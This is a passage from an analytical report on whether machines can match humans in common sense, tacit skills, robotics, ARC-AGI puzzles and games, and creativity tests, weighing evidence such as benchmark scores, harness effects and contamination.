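Gevers and colleagues also reworded WinoGrande sentences, and all the models they tested did worse on the new versions. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%, and a mid-sized version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 74% to 68%. They found little sign that the models had memorised the original sentences. People seem to cope well with altered items. In *EvoGrad* (Sun and Emami, 2024), three people averaged 95% and 93% on two sets of modified schemas.

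The drop is evidence that the models depended on wording, but it probably overstates the problem. The rewording moved the blank to the end of each sentence, which also changed how the researchers calculated the score. Some of the new sentences were awkward, and in a sample of 100, only 85 were accepted by all three human checkers. The models were also small or old by the standards of 2026.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, but not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to solve the items because people seem to use it, and they now think that was a mistake. Their conclusion is fair, though a little convenient, since it came just after a machine passed the test. They suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken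 or written instructions. LLMs now routinely do both, though they make mistakes. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often they make silly mistakes and whether they understand what they say, which a later section discusses.

### Forty years of writing common sense down

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began to build Cyc, a giant collection of common-sense facts and rules, an approach that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. Early medical programs had made mistakes that no doctor would make, and researchers hoped that a store of ordinary knowledge would prevent such mistakes.

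Cyc's staff wrote its entries in a formal language based on logic. One entry might state that every person has a mother, and another that a mother is older than her child. Given that Ann is a person, the program can then derive that Ann's mother is older than Ann, even though no one entered that fact. A finite list of entries can therefore yield an unlimited number of facts, which answers Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs.

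After forty years of work, Cyc had about 25 million entries, but these had never been enough to make an expert program behave like a human, according to *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (*American Scientist*, 2019), by the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis. They report that some programs built from experts' rules were useful, and one that chose parts for computer orders reportedly saved its owner $25 million a year. But experts often couldn't explain how they made their decisions, so programmers couldn't turn those decisions into rules.

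Cyc's failure is strong evidence against writing common sense down by hand. It doesn't prove that the method can't work, because a larger or better-organised hand-written collection might have worked. It also has no direct bearing on machines that acquire knowledge in other ways.

### Denning's version of the argument

The best-known statement of the underlying idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." He called such knowledge *tacit*. For example, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

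Denning has now made tacit knowledge the basis of a permanent limit. His book *Turing's Mistake* (2026) came out in July 2026, and its publisher summarised the argument in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks elude machine learning:

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
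- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning calls his main argument "the representation problem". A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form it can recognise. Denning argues that we can't encode tacit knowledge, because we can't say what it is and don't know what to measure in the body to find it. For example, a virtuoso violinist can play beautifully but can't tell a pupil how to do it. Denning concludes that we can't give the skill to a machine either.

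"Encode" here can mean that a person writes the knowledge down or that a physical object stores it. Denning gives good evidence that people often can't write their knowledge down, but his conclusion depends on the much stronger claim that a machine can't store it in any form.

Engineers can train a neural network to recognise faces without stating a rule for doing so. They give it many photographs labelled with the right names. The network starts with more or less random numbers, called weights, and guesses. After each batch of guesses, a procedure works out how every weight contributed to the errors and changes it slightly to reduce them. After enough rounds, the network can usually name the same people in new photographs. The engineers still couldn't find a rule for recognising anyone by reading the weights.

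*AI and Tacit Knowledge* (2021) describes the history of AI as a move from tasks that people can explain to tasks that they can do but not explain. The change came when the internet supplied enough labelled pictures, voices and text for machines to learn from. AlphaGo's policy network is another example of a machine learning a skill that people have but can't fully explain.

Denning accepts part of this, since he expects neural networks to develop a "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't understand. But if a machine can have knowledge nobody has put into words, human knowledge can't be beyond machines just because it is hard to put into words. Denning needs another reason, and the one he gives is that a robot without a biological body can't grasp how a musician feels. That may be true, but it concerns experience rather than how well the robot plays.

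Learning from examples has limits of its own. The examples must contain the relevant information, and a sound recording of a violinist leaves out the pressure of the bow. The learner also needs some signal of success. A Go program can count its wins, but no simple count shows whether a violin solo was moving. Both problems are serious for some skills, but neither depends on whether a person can explain the skill. This report later discusses a more general argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that practical intelligence can't be modelled mathematically at all.

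### Which kinds of tacit knowledge have a measure?

Common sense has many measures, including the Winograd schemas. Davis had listed 157 benchmarks by 2022. Each covers only a small part of the subject, but together they can test most specific claims about what machines can't do.

Performance skills are also measurable when there is a winner, a finishing time or a panel of judges who don't know which performer is the machine.

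Denning's claim about feelings is harder to assess because it can be read in two ways. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six LLMs five tests that psychologists use to measure how well people recognise and manage emotions. The LLMs averaged 81% correct, against 56% for the people in earlier studies. If the claim is about knowing what someone is likely to feel and what would help, these results are evidence against it. If it is about having feelings, no test score could settle it, so it falls outside the question of measurable abilities.

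Culture, too, can be measured only in part so far. Tests can cover customs, history and manners, and the CHC scorecard includes culture under general knowledge, where GPT-5 did well. But Denning means something closer to belonging to a community and sharing its assumptions and moods, and there is no agreed way to score that. Everyday dealings with people fall between the two, since researchers can score a single conversation or negotiation, but can't so easily score whether someone is a good neighbour for ten years.

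### Moravec's paradox and the argument from the body

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills at seeing and moving. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. Children develop in the opposite order, learning to recognise faces and pick things up long before they can reason about a chess position.

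Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these abilities so efficient that we barely notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard partly because people are not very good at it. So how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

A second reason, which has become more important since LLMs arrived, is probably that the internet holds an enormous amount of text but very little data on physical skills, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato. Neither reason implies a permanent limit, because better engineering can make up for evolution's head start and robots can collect the missing data. Moravec expected robots to match people within a few decades.

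Dreyfus went further, arguing that people notice what matters in a situation partly because they have bodies with needs and skills. Someone carrying a hot pan across a kitchen sees an open drawer as an obstacle and an empty worktop as a place to put the pan down, without first listing the properties of every object in the room. *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* summarises his conclusion that computers can't acquire intelligence at all because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice.

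The Winograd results count against this broad conclusion, at least as far as tests can measure intelligence. A language model can work out why a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase without ever having packed one. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the model's knowledge is second-hand, because it learned from text by people who had packed suitcases. This is true, but it explains how a machine without a body could acquire the knowledge, which Dreyfus said it couldn't do.

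His argument is more plausible for physical skills, where second-hand knowledge is much less use. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a book.

### Driving

*The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) reports that Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins also doubted that computers would drive, but for a different reason. He thought machines might acquire the bodily part of a skill, such as keeping a bicycle upright, but not what he called collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a society. In traffic, this includes knowing when another driver is letting you go first, which drivers signal differently in Rome than in Stockholm.

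Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several cities. Researchers at Waymo compared the crash record of the company's cars over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

This analysis is Waymo's own. The cars drive only in areas the company has prepared for, and staff can advise them remotely when they get stuck, so the analysis doesn't show that a machine could drive anywhere a person can. But it does refute the claim that computers could never drive. The cars could hardly manage city traffic without some of the social knowledge Collins had in mind.

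### Table tennis

Table tennis is a harder test of speed and control. The ball arrives within a fraction of a second, often with heavy spin, and the opponent tries to make it difficult to return.

Sony's table tennis robot Ace played seven people in Tokyo in April 2025. The matches followed international rules and had licensed umpires, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* says the five "elite" players had over ten years of experience and trained about 20 hours a week. The other two were professionals in the Japanese league. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* gives the number of games and reports a second round against new opponents.

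| Date | Opponents | Matches Ace won | Games Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 5 elite players | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| April 2025 | 2 professionals | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| December 2025 | 2 elite players and 2 professionals | 3 of 4 | Not given |

In December, Ace beat one professional and lost only to another. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports Sony's claim that Ace beat professionals again in March 2026. The April matches are the best evidence because they appear in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. In those matches, Ace was slightly better than the elite players and much worse than the professionals. The later results suggest that the gap with professionals has narrowed, but they cover few matches and come from Sony. None of these results shows that Ace could beat the best players in the world.

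Ace learned by trial and error, not from a description of good technique. People won points against it mostly with fast topspin shots that were harder than their average shot, while Ace won with a variety of shots that were no harder than usual. Nature Asia reports that after watching one of Ace's shots, the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura said he had never thought it possible, but now believed people could do it too. The robot had therefore taught an expert something about a skill that Denning says we can't communicate to machines.

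The comparison isn't entirely even. Ace sees the table through nine cameras placed around it, plus three systems that measure the ball's spin, while a person has two eyes that move with the head. Its arm has eight joints, and Sony built it for this one game. These differences don't matter to whether a machine can win at table tennis, but Ace is little evidence that machines have the general bodily skill Dreyfus described, because it can't do anything else.

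Humanoid robots match the human body more closely, but they are much worse at table tennis. In August 2026 one exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The leader of one of the competing teams told the Beijing newspaper 新京报 that Ding was in effect feeding it the ball to keep the rally going, though she sent some shots much wider than those in its training (*对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*, 2026). Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots at the Games relied on ten cameras mounted around the table, not on cameras of their own. In the competition the robots played only each other, so there is no human score to compare them with.

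### Hands and housework

The result of a dexterity test depends heavily on the kind of machine tested. In 2025 a machine built by students at Purdue University solved a Rubik's cube in 0.103 seconds, about thirty times as fast as the human record. It held the cube in a frame and turned each face with a motor. In 2019 OpenAI tried the task with a robot hand shaped like a human one, which succeeded in only 20% of attempts on the hardest scrambles. The difficulty was turning the cube without dropping it, which a person with practice can do while talking.

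More recent robots can handle softer and messier things. In December 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots that turned a sock inside out, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan, though not reliably. The company ran the tests itself and had trained the robots specifically for these tasks. Most adults would do them faster and succeed nearly every time.

When a robot fails at such a task, it may have clumsy hands or a poor controller, and only the controller is relevant to intelligence. One way to find the cause is to have a person steer the same robot. If the person succeeds where the program fails, the hands were good enough for the task.

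The BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers ran in 2025, allows roughly this comparison. It consisted of 50 household tasks in a simulated home, such as tidying a room or preparing food, and many took several minutes. People steering the simulated robot had first recorded 10,000 demonstrations for the programs to learn from. The winning program earned 26% of the available points, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. So the robot's body could do the tasks, but the program controlling it was far behind the people. However, simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones, and a result from 2025 is already fairly old in this field.

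The claim that no robot will ever match an ordinary adult at housework is therefore still open. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once proposed a simple test of whether a robot could walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and cope with anything unusual about them. A full comparison would include many chores in many homes, and ordinary adults who were also new to those homes would do the same chores. Some of those adults should do them by operating the robot, so that a failure of its hands isn't counted as a failure of its intelligence.

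## Unfamiliar puzzles: the ARC-AGI tests

A stranger's kitchen is a hard test for a robot partly because nobody can train the robot on that particular kitchen. François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, thought that any good test of intelligence should have this property. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles for measuring it in people and machines. The puzzles have since had two harder successors, and the three tests now go by the names ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. ("ARC" stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.)

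### Why skill at chess isn't enough

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would have worked for many other skills too. We can safely assume that the person is intelligent. We can't assume the same of a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' knowledge or from an enormous amount of practice. Chollet says that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like in these two ways. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played nearly five million games of Go against itself before it beat the older AlphaGo. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

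Chollet's formal definition of intelligence is roughly a fraction. The top measures how far a system's new skills go beyond anything it was prepared for, and the bottom adds up the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needed fewer practice games counts as more intelligent. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs, so nobody can calculate the fraction exactly, and the same is true of Legg and Hutter's score for the same reason.

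Psychologists make a similar distinction between fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is what they have already learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the intuitive idea of intelligence reduces entirely to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. One manifestation is enough here, because the claim that machines will never surpass humans needs to hold for only one part of intelligence.

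Chollet thought that machines learned less efficiently than people, and that building up skill at one task after another would not close the gap. He didn't say that machines would never close it, and his 2019 paper even discusses what a program that solved his puzzles might look like. In December 2024 he said the gap will have closed, and artificial general intelligence will be here, when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

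### Coloured grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as removing everything except the largest structure. Under that rule, if the first grid contained a red blob of four cells, a blue one of nine and a green one of six, the second would contain only the blue one.

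Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one is little help with the next. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world. They rely on knowledge Chollet considers nearly innate in people, such as a basic sense of geometry and the idea that objects hold together.

People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, but they don't solve them all. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues gave the puzzles to over 1,700 people online, who averaged 64% on the harder of the two public sets. Almost every puzzle was solved by at least one participant.

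Machines scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations such as rotating a shape or filling a gap. Ordinary LLMs scored even lower. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5% by briefly retraining its network on each puzzle's examples before answering.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3. The model was a *reasoning model*, an LLM trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 75.7% on held-out puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version partly on public ARC puzzles, and ARC Prize later put the cost of the cheaper run at about $200 per puzzle. Still, five years after the test was released,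 a machine had beaten the average person's score on similar puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the price of an answer

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. A puzzle may apply several rules in sequence, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer from the examples. Over 400 untrained people tried the puzzles in person, and the designers kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. A puzzle took about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as in the previous version, and the average tester got about 60% right.

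In May 2025 leading models scored about 3%. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own figure of 95.0%. That isn't surprising, since *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reported in July that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed 90% on both of the first two tests. In under a year and a half, machines went from scoring far below the average tester to scoring far above.

The yearly contest is harder in one respect, because entries can spend only $50 on computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. ARC Prize reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. In the next contest, four teams passed the 85% target and the winner reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). These December 2026 figures come from a news site, so they are less certain than ARC Prize's own, though the contest rules confirm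 the target.

ARC Prize plots cost beside score because it considers efficiency part of intelligence. But cost is only a loose substitute for efficiency as Chollet defines it, since it mainly reflects how much computation the answer took, not how much knowledge or experience the system needed. A program can also be extremely cheap to run without solving many puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one with no neural network that scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

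### What secret puzzles can't prevent

ARC Prize publishes some items for practice and keeps others secret for the official scores, so that a model can't do well from memory alone. Contest entries run on computers the organisers control, so the items used to score them can stay fully private. Testing a commercial model means sending the items to its owner's computers, so ARC Prize uses a separate "semi-private" set for this and accepts a small risk that the items will leak.

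Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't stop developers from training models on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check its solutions by computer and train on the successful attempts. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle will probably resemble something in the training data, even if nobody has leaked it.

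The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence is a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3. The model was given grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for, yet the trace used ARC's own colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on that.

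A small specialised model is clearer evidence that practice can raise a score. Cognizant's researchers trained a neural network only on ARC data. It had 75 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading LLM. Training and answering together took about four hours on one chip, and the network solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and it has no other use. So a machine can do well on the first test without the general learning ability that Chollet wanted to measure.

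The high scores therefore show that machines can solve these puzzles. They are weaker evidence that machines can learn something unfamiliar as efficiently as people, because the puzzles may have become familiar.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games come with no instructions on what the keys do or how to win.

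The game cd82 shows a picture in the top left corner and a container that the player can turn and use to pour paint. The player must line up the container and dip it to reproduce the picture. An adult might guess this quickly after pressing a few keys. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected these actions to the picture.

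That example comes from an ARC Prize study of 160 games played by two models, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified one game as possibly Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted its moves on that assumption.

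The designers did more this time to make the games unfamiliar. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less. The foundation also published a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a score on those games proves nothing.

To get human scores, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game, without instructions, and was asked to stop after about 20 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and a game could go into the test only if at least two of them completed every level.

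This is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. The human test was also less strict about prior experience than it looks, since many of the testers had presumably played a lot of video games.

### Scoring one level

A machine's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes. The foundation ranks the people who finished the level by their number of actions and uses the middle one as the human baseline. If *h* is that person's number of actions and *a* is the machine's, the level score is

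(*h* / *a*)²

Suppose the middle person finishes a level in 30 actions and the machine takes 40. Then *h*/*a* is 0.75, and the machine scores the square of that, about 56%. If it takes 60 actions, it scores 25%. ARC Prize stops the run at 150 actions, five times the human number, when finishing the level would score 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which total 15. If our invented level is the fourth, the machine's 56% adds 15 percentage points to its score for the game, out of a possible 27 or so. A machine can score slightly over 100% on a level by beating the human number, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

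Only actions in the game count. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a machine can do any amount of computation between actions without losing points. This favours machines, because a person who thinks for too long runs out of time. Squaring disadvantages machines, because it makes a moderately wasteful one look very bad.

Scores also depend on the choice of human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which used the second-best of the ten people. In April the foundation's revised paper used the middle finisher instead, and Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%. This easier baseline still excludes everyone who gave up on the level, so a typical tester would probably score below 100%.

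### 62.7% or 99.9%?

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two record scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same 55 semi-private games. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software around the model.

An LLM playing one of these games gets a new request at every turn and can use only what the harness includes in that request. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can pass notes to its next turn, but the harness discards the rest of its reasoning. With the "Provider Adapter" harness, the model gets its earlier reasoning back. When the text grows too long, the software condenses the older parts, a process called compaction.

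OpenAI had objected in July to the standard arrangement, under which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, OpenAI measured the model at 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports both figures and ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out such company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. One complaint was that ARC Prize might have tested the model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

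The table shows how the scores have changed. The December figures are from Faisal's report.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
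| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Astra has two scores that could be compared with a person's. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher one. The case against using that score is that it came from a harness rather than the model (Constantin, 2026).

Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 using a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the improvement was weak evidence of the model's ability to deal with new ones.

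The case for the higher score is that the adapter supplies no strategy. Chollet doesn't allow a harness if someone made it to solve the test or put knowledge of the test into it. He allows general settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He accepts that using different settings for different companies makes models harder to compare, but thinks this is tolerable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

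A person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. If people had to play from their own notes, with no other memory of the previous turn, the test would be a poor measure of how well they learn games. The higher score therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, though the lower one is better for comparing models with each other. A claim that machines will never surpass humans also covers any machine that anyone could build, which surely includes a model with general-purpose memory software.

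The remaining doubt is whether developers prepared their models for this test. By September OpenAI knew that retained reasoning and compaction made a huge difference on it, and could have improved both with the test in mind. Developers could also have trained models on thousands of invented games, as the foundation suspects they did with puzzles. People outside the companies can't easily check either possibility.

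ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This must refer to the adapter run, because a model that did so well on nearly every level couldn't have scored only 62.7%. This result is the best evidence that a machine has surpassed ordinary people at this task. It doesn't show that Astra can beat the best players, because levels give almost no extra credit for beating the median person.

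People are still far cheaper than Astra. The adapter run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The human testers received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they solved, and got through about nine games each, or roughly $13 to $21 per game. Astra is therefore more efficient than people only in that it needs fewer moves, though the cost gap will probably shrink, as it did with the grid puzzles.

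### Does replacing a beaten test move the goalposts?

People have long complained that as soon as a computer can do something, critics decide that it never required intelligence. Chollet sided with the critics in 2019. He argued that when a program plays superb chess, the intelligence belongs to the researchers who wrote it.

This reply works less well for his own tests. He designed ARC so that developers couldn't get a high score just by adding data or built-in knowledge. If a high score still doesn't count because the developers trained for it, then the design failed, which is as much a reason to doubt the next test as to doubt the machine. The low scores before 2024 would also partly reflect how little effort had gone into puzzles of this kind.

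The size of the gap when a new test comes out is misleading too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers tried early games on both people and AI systems, and excluded any game that fewer than two of ten people could finish. A test built this way will always show people far ahead at first. The 0.50% at launch was measured on 55 carefully chosen games, and a random sample of unfamiliar tasks would probably have shown a much smaller gap.

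The designers could nonetheless find such games, so by Chollet's criterion the gap between LLMs and humans had not closed. In March 2026 LLMs could write software and solve hard mathematical problems, but they failed almost completely at games that members of the public could finish in under ten minutes.

But for centuries there could always be some task that people find easy and machines can't do, even if machines eventually mastered every one of these tasks. A permanent limit would require a particular ability that machines never master, and the ARC tests offer no candidate, because machines have improved enormously on each of them.

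Machines are also closing the gaps faster. They took five years from the publication of ARC-AGI-1 to reach 75% on it. They took at most 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 if we accept the adapter score. Much of the speed may come from the money and attention that the tests now attract, and a fourth test could last longer.

ARC Prize plans to launch another test in early 2027, according to Faisal. It is meant to measure whether a machine can invent new ideas, which the earlier tests mostly left out. It will be harder to score, because a grid puzzle has one right answer and a game has a fixed way to win, but nobody can write down in advance what a new idea should look like.

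## Creativity

The claim that machines can't produce new ideas is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, in the 1830s but never completed it. Ada Lovelace wrote in her 1843 notes on the design that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to tell it to do.

Turing thought this was a fair conclusion from the evidence Lovelace had. But he pointed out that the engine was a general computer, so in principle it could have mimicked any digital machine that originated things, if such a machine is possible.

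One of Alan Turing's replies to the claim that no machine can do anything new was that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out all the consequences of their instructions. This shows that people can write a machine's rules without knowing what it will produce. But a pair of dice can surprise us too, so surprise isn't enough to show creativity.

Turing also replied that a person's original work may only be the growth of a seed planted by teaching. If learning from others rules out originality, then people aren't original either. This suggests that tracing where an idea came from won't settle whether machines are creative, though it doesn't show that they are.

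We can measure creativity by judging the ideas themselves. Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and useful. A good test would give people and machines the same open-ended task and have judges rate how new and useful the results are, without knowing who produced them. It would also need more than one human baseline, because people differ in how readily they produce ideas. Turing thought that most minds, given an idea, produce less than one in return on average, and that only a few produce a whole theory.

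### Uses for a brick

The best-known test of creativity is the Alternate Uses Task, in which people list uses for a common object such as a brick. Using the brick as a paperweight is a more creative answer than building a house with it. Raters usually count the answers (fluency) and the different kinds of use (flexibility), and judge how rare each answer is among everyone who took the test (originality).

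How rare an answer is can change over time. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone, which was a rare answer a decade earlier but had become one of the most common. People who give more answers also have more chances to give a rare one.

This second problem is worse with machines, because an LLM can list a hundred uses in seconds. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared GPT-4 with 151 people and found GPT-4's answers more original, even when they matched the number of answers afterwards by sampling from its longer lists. According to Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, the machine's advantage was only moderate when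 researchers limited the machine in advance to as many answers as people gave.

### How to score a list of words

Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task to avoid these problems. People have to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a computer scores the first seven valid ones.

The scoring program represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on which words appear near it in billions of web pages. Words that people use in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two words is

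100 × (1 − cos *θ*)

where *θ* is the angle between their vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 100 if they are at right angles. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is the average of the 21 distances.

One person's list was bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes and tree. It had these distances:

| | bag | bee | burger | feast | office | shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
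| **bee** | 77 | | | | | |
| **burger** | 74 | 76 | | | | |
| **feast** | 85 | 77 | 61 | | | |
| **office** | 81 | 90 | 86 | 92 | | |
| **shoes** | 50 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 79 | |
| **tree** | 73 | 59 | 86 | 73 | 78 | 80 |

The distances add up to 1,638, and dividing by 21 gives 78, which is about average. Bag and shoes lowered this person's score the most, since shops often sell them together. A list of seven body parts scored only 50. Hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin scored 95, which is very high.

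People's scores on the word test are somewhat related to their results on other tests of creativity. The correlation with originality on the Alternate Uses Task was about 0.3 in the full samples and 0.5 among people who had followed the instructions most closely. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. When 50 people retook the word test two weeks later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.73.

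### 100,000 people against the models

The largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), uses this test and includes the scores of 100,000 people in five English-speaking countries, balanced by age and sex. These people had heard about the test and chosen to take it online, so they may have been better with words than the general population.

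The main comparison included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3, GeminiPro and four smaller open models. The researchers gave each model the test 500 times, starting a new conversation each time. They then added models released between January 2023 and June 2025.

GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, GeminiPro scored about the same, and the other models in the main comparison scored lower. Several models outside the main comparison also beat the average person. Increasing GPT-4's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, raised its score. At the highest temperature tested, its average score was 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

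The most creative tenth of people, however, had a higher average score than every model tested, as did the most creative half. In a preprint of the study, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues called this "a ceiling that current LLMs still fail to surpass".

The comparison with the top human groups is somewhat biased against the machines. The researchers chose the top tenth by their scores on this same test, so the group includes people who happened to think of unusually good words that day. They compared this group with a model's average over all its attempts, not its best tenth.

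Luck might explain the top half's lead over GPT-4, but probably not the top tenth's. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half average about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. With a retest correlation of 0.73, the same people would average about 0.58 on a second attempt, ahead of about 72% of people and roughly level with GPT-4 at its highest temperature. The top tenth would fall from about 1.75 to 1.28, still well ahead of GPT-4.

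The model's settings matter too. Chen and Ding (2023) reported in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 beat 96% of people when it always chose the most probable next word. If people's scores follow a bell curve, that is about the average score of the top tenth. But a model with this setting normally gives the same list every time, so the result may show only that GPT-4 can produce one very good list.

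### Literary writing

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested a task closer to writing a story than listing words is. They had three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and writers with master's degrees in creative writing, mostly from leading American programmes, write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

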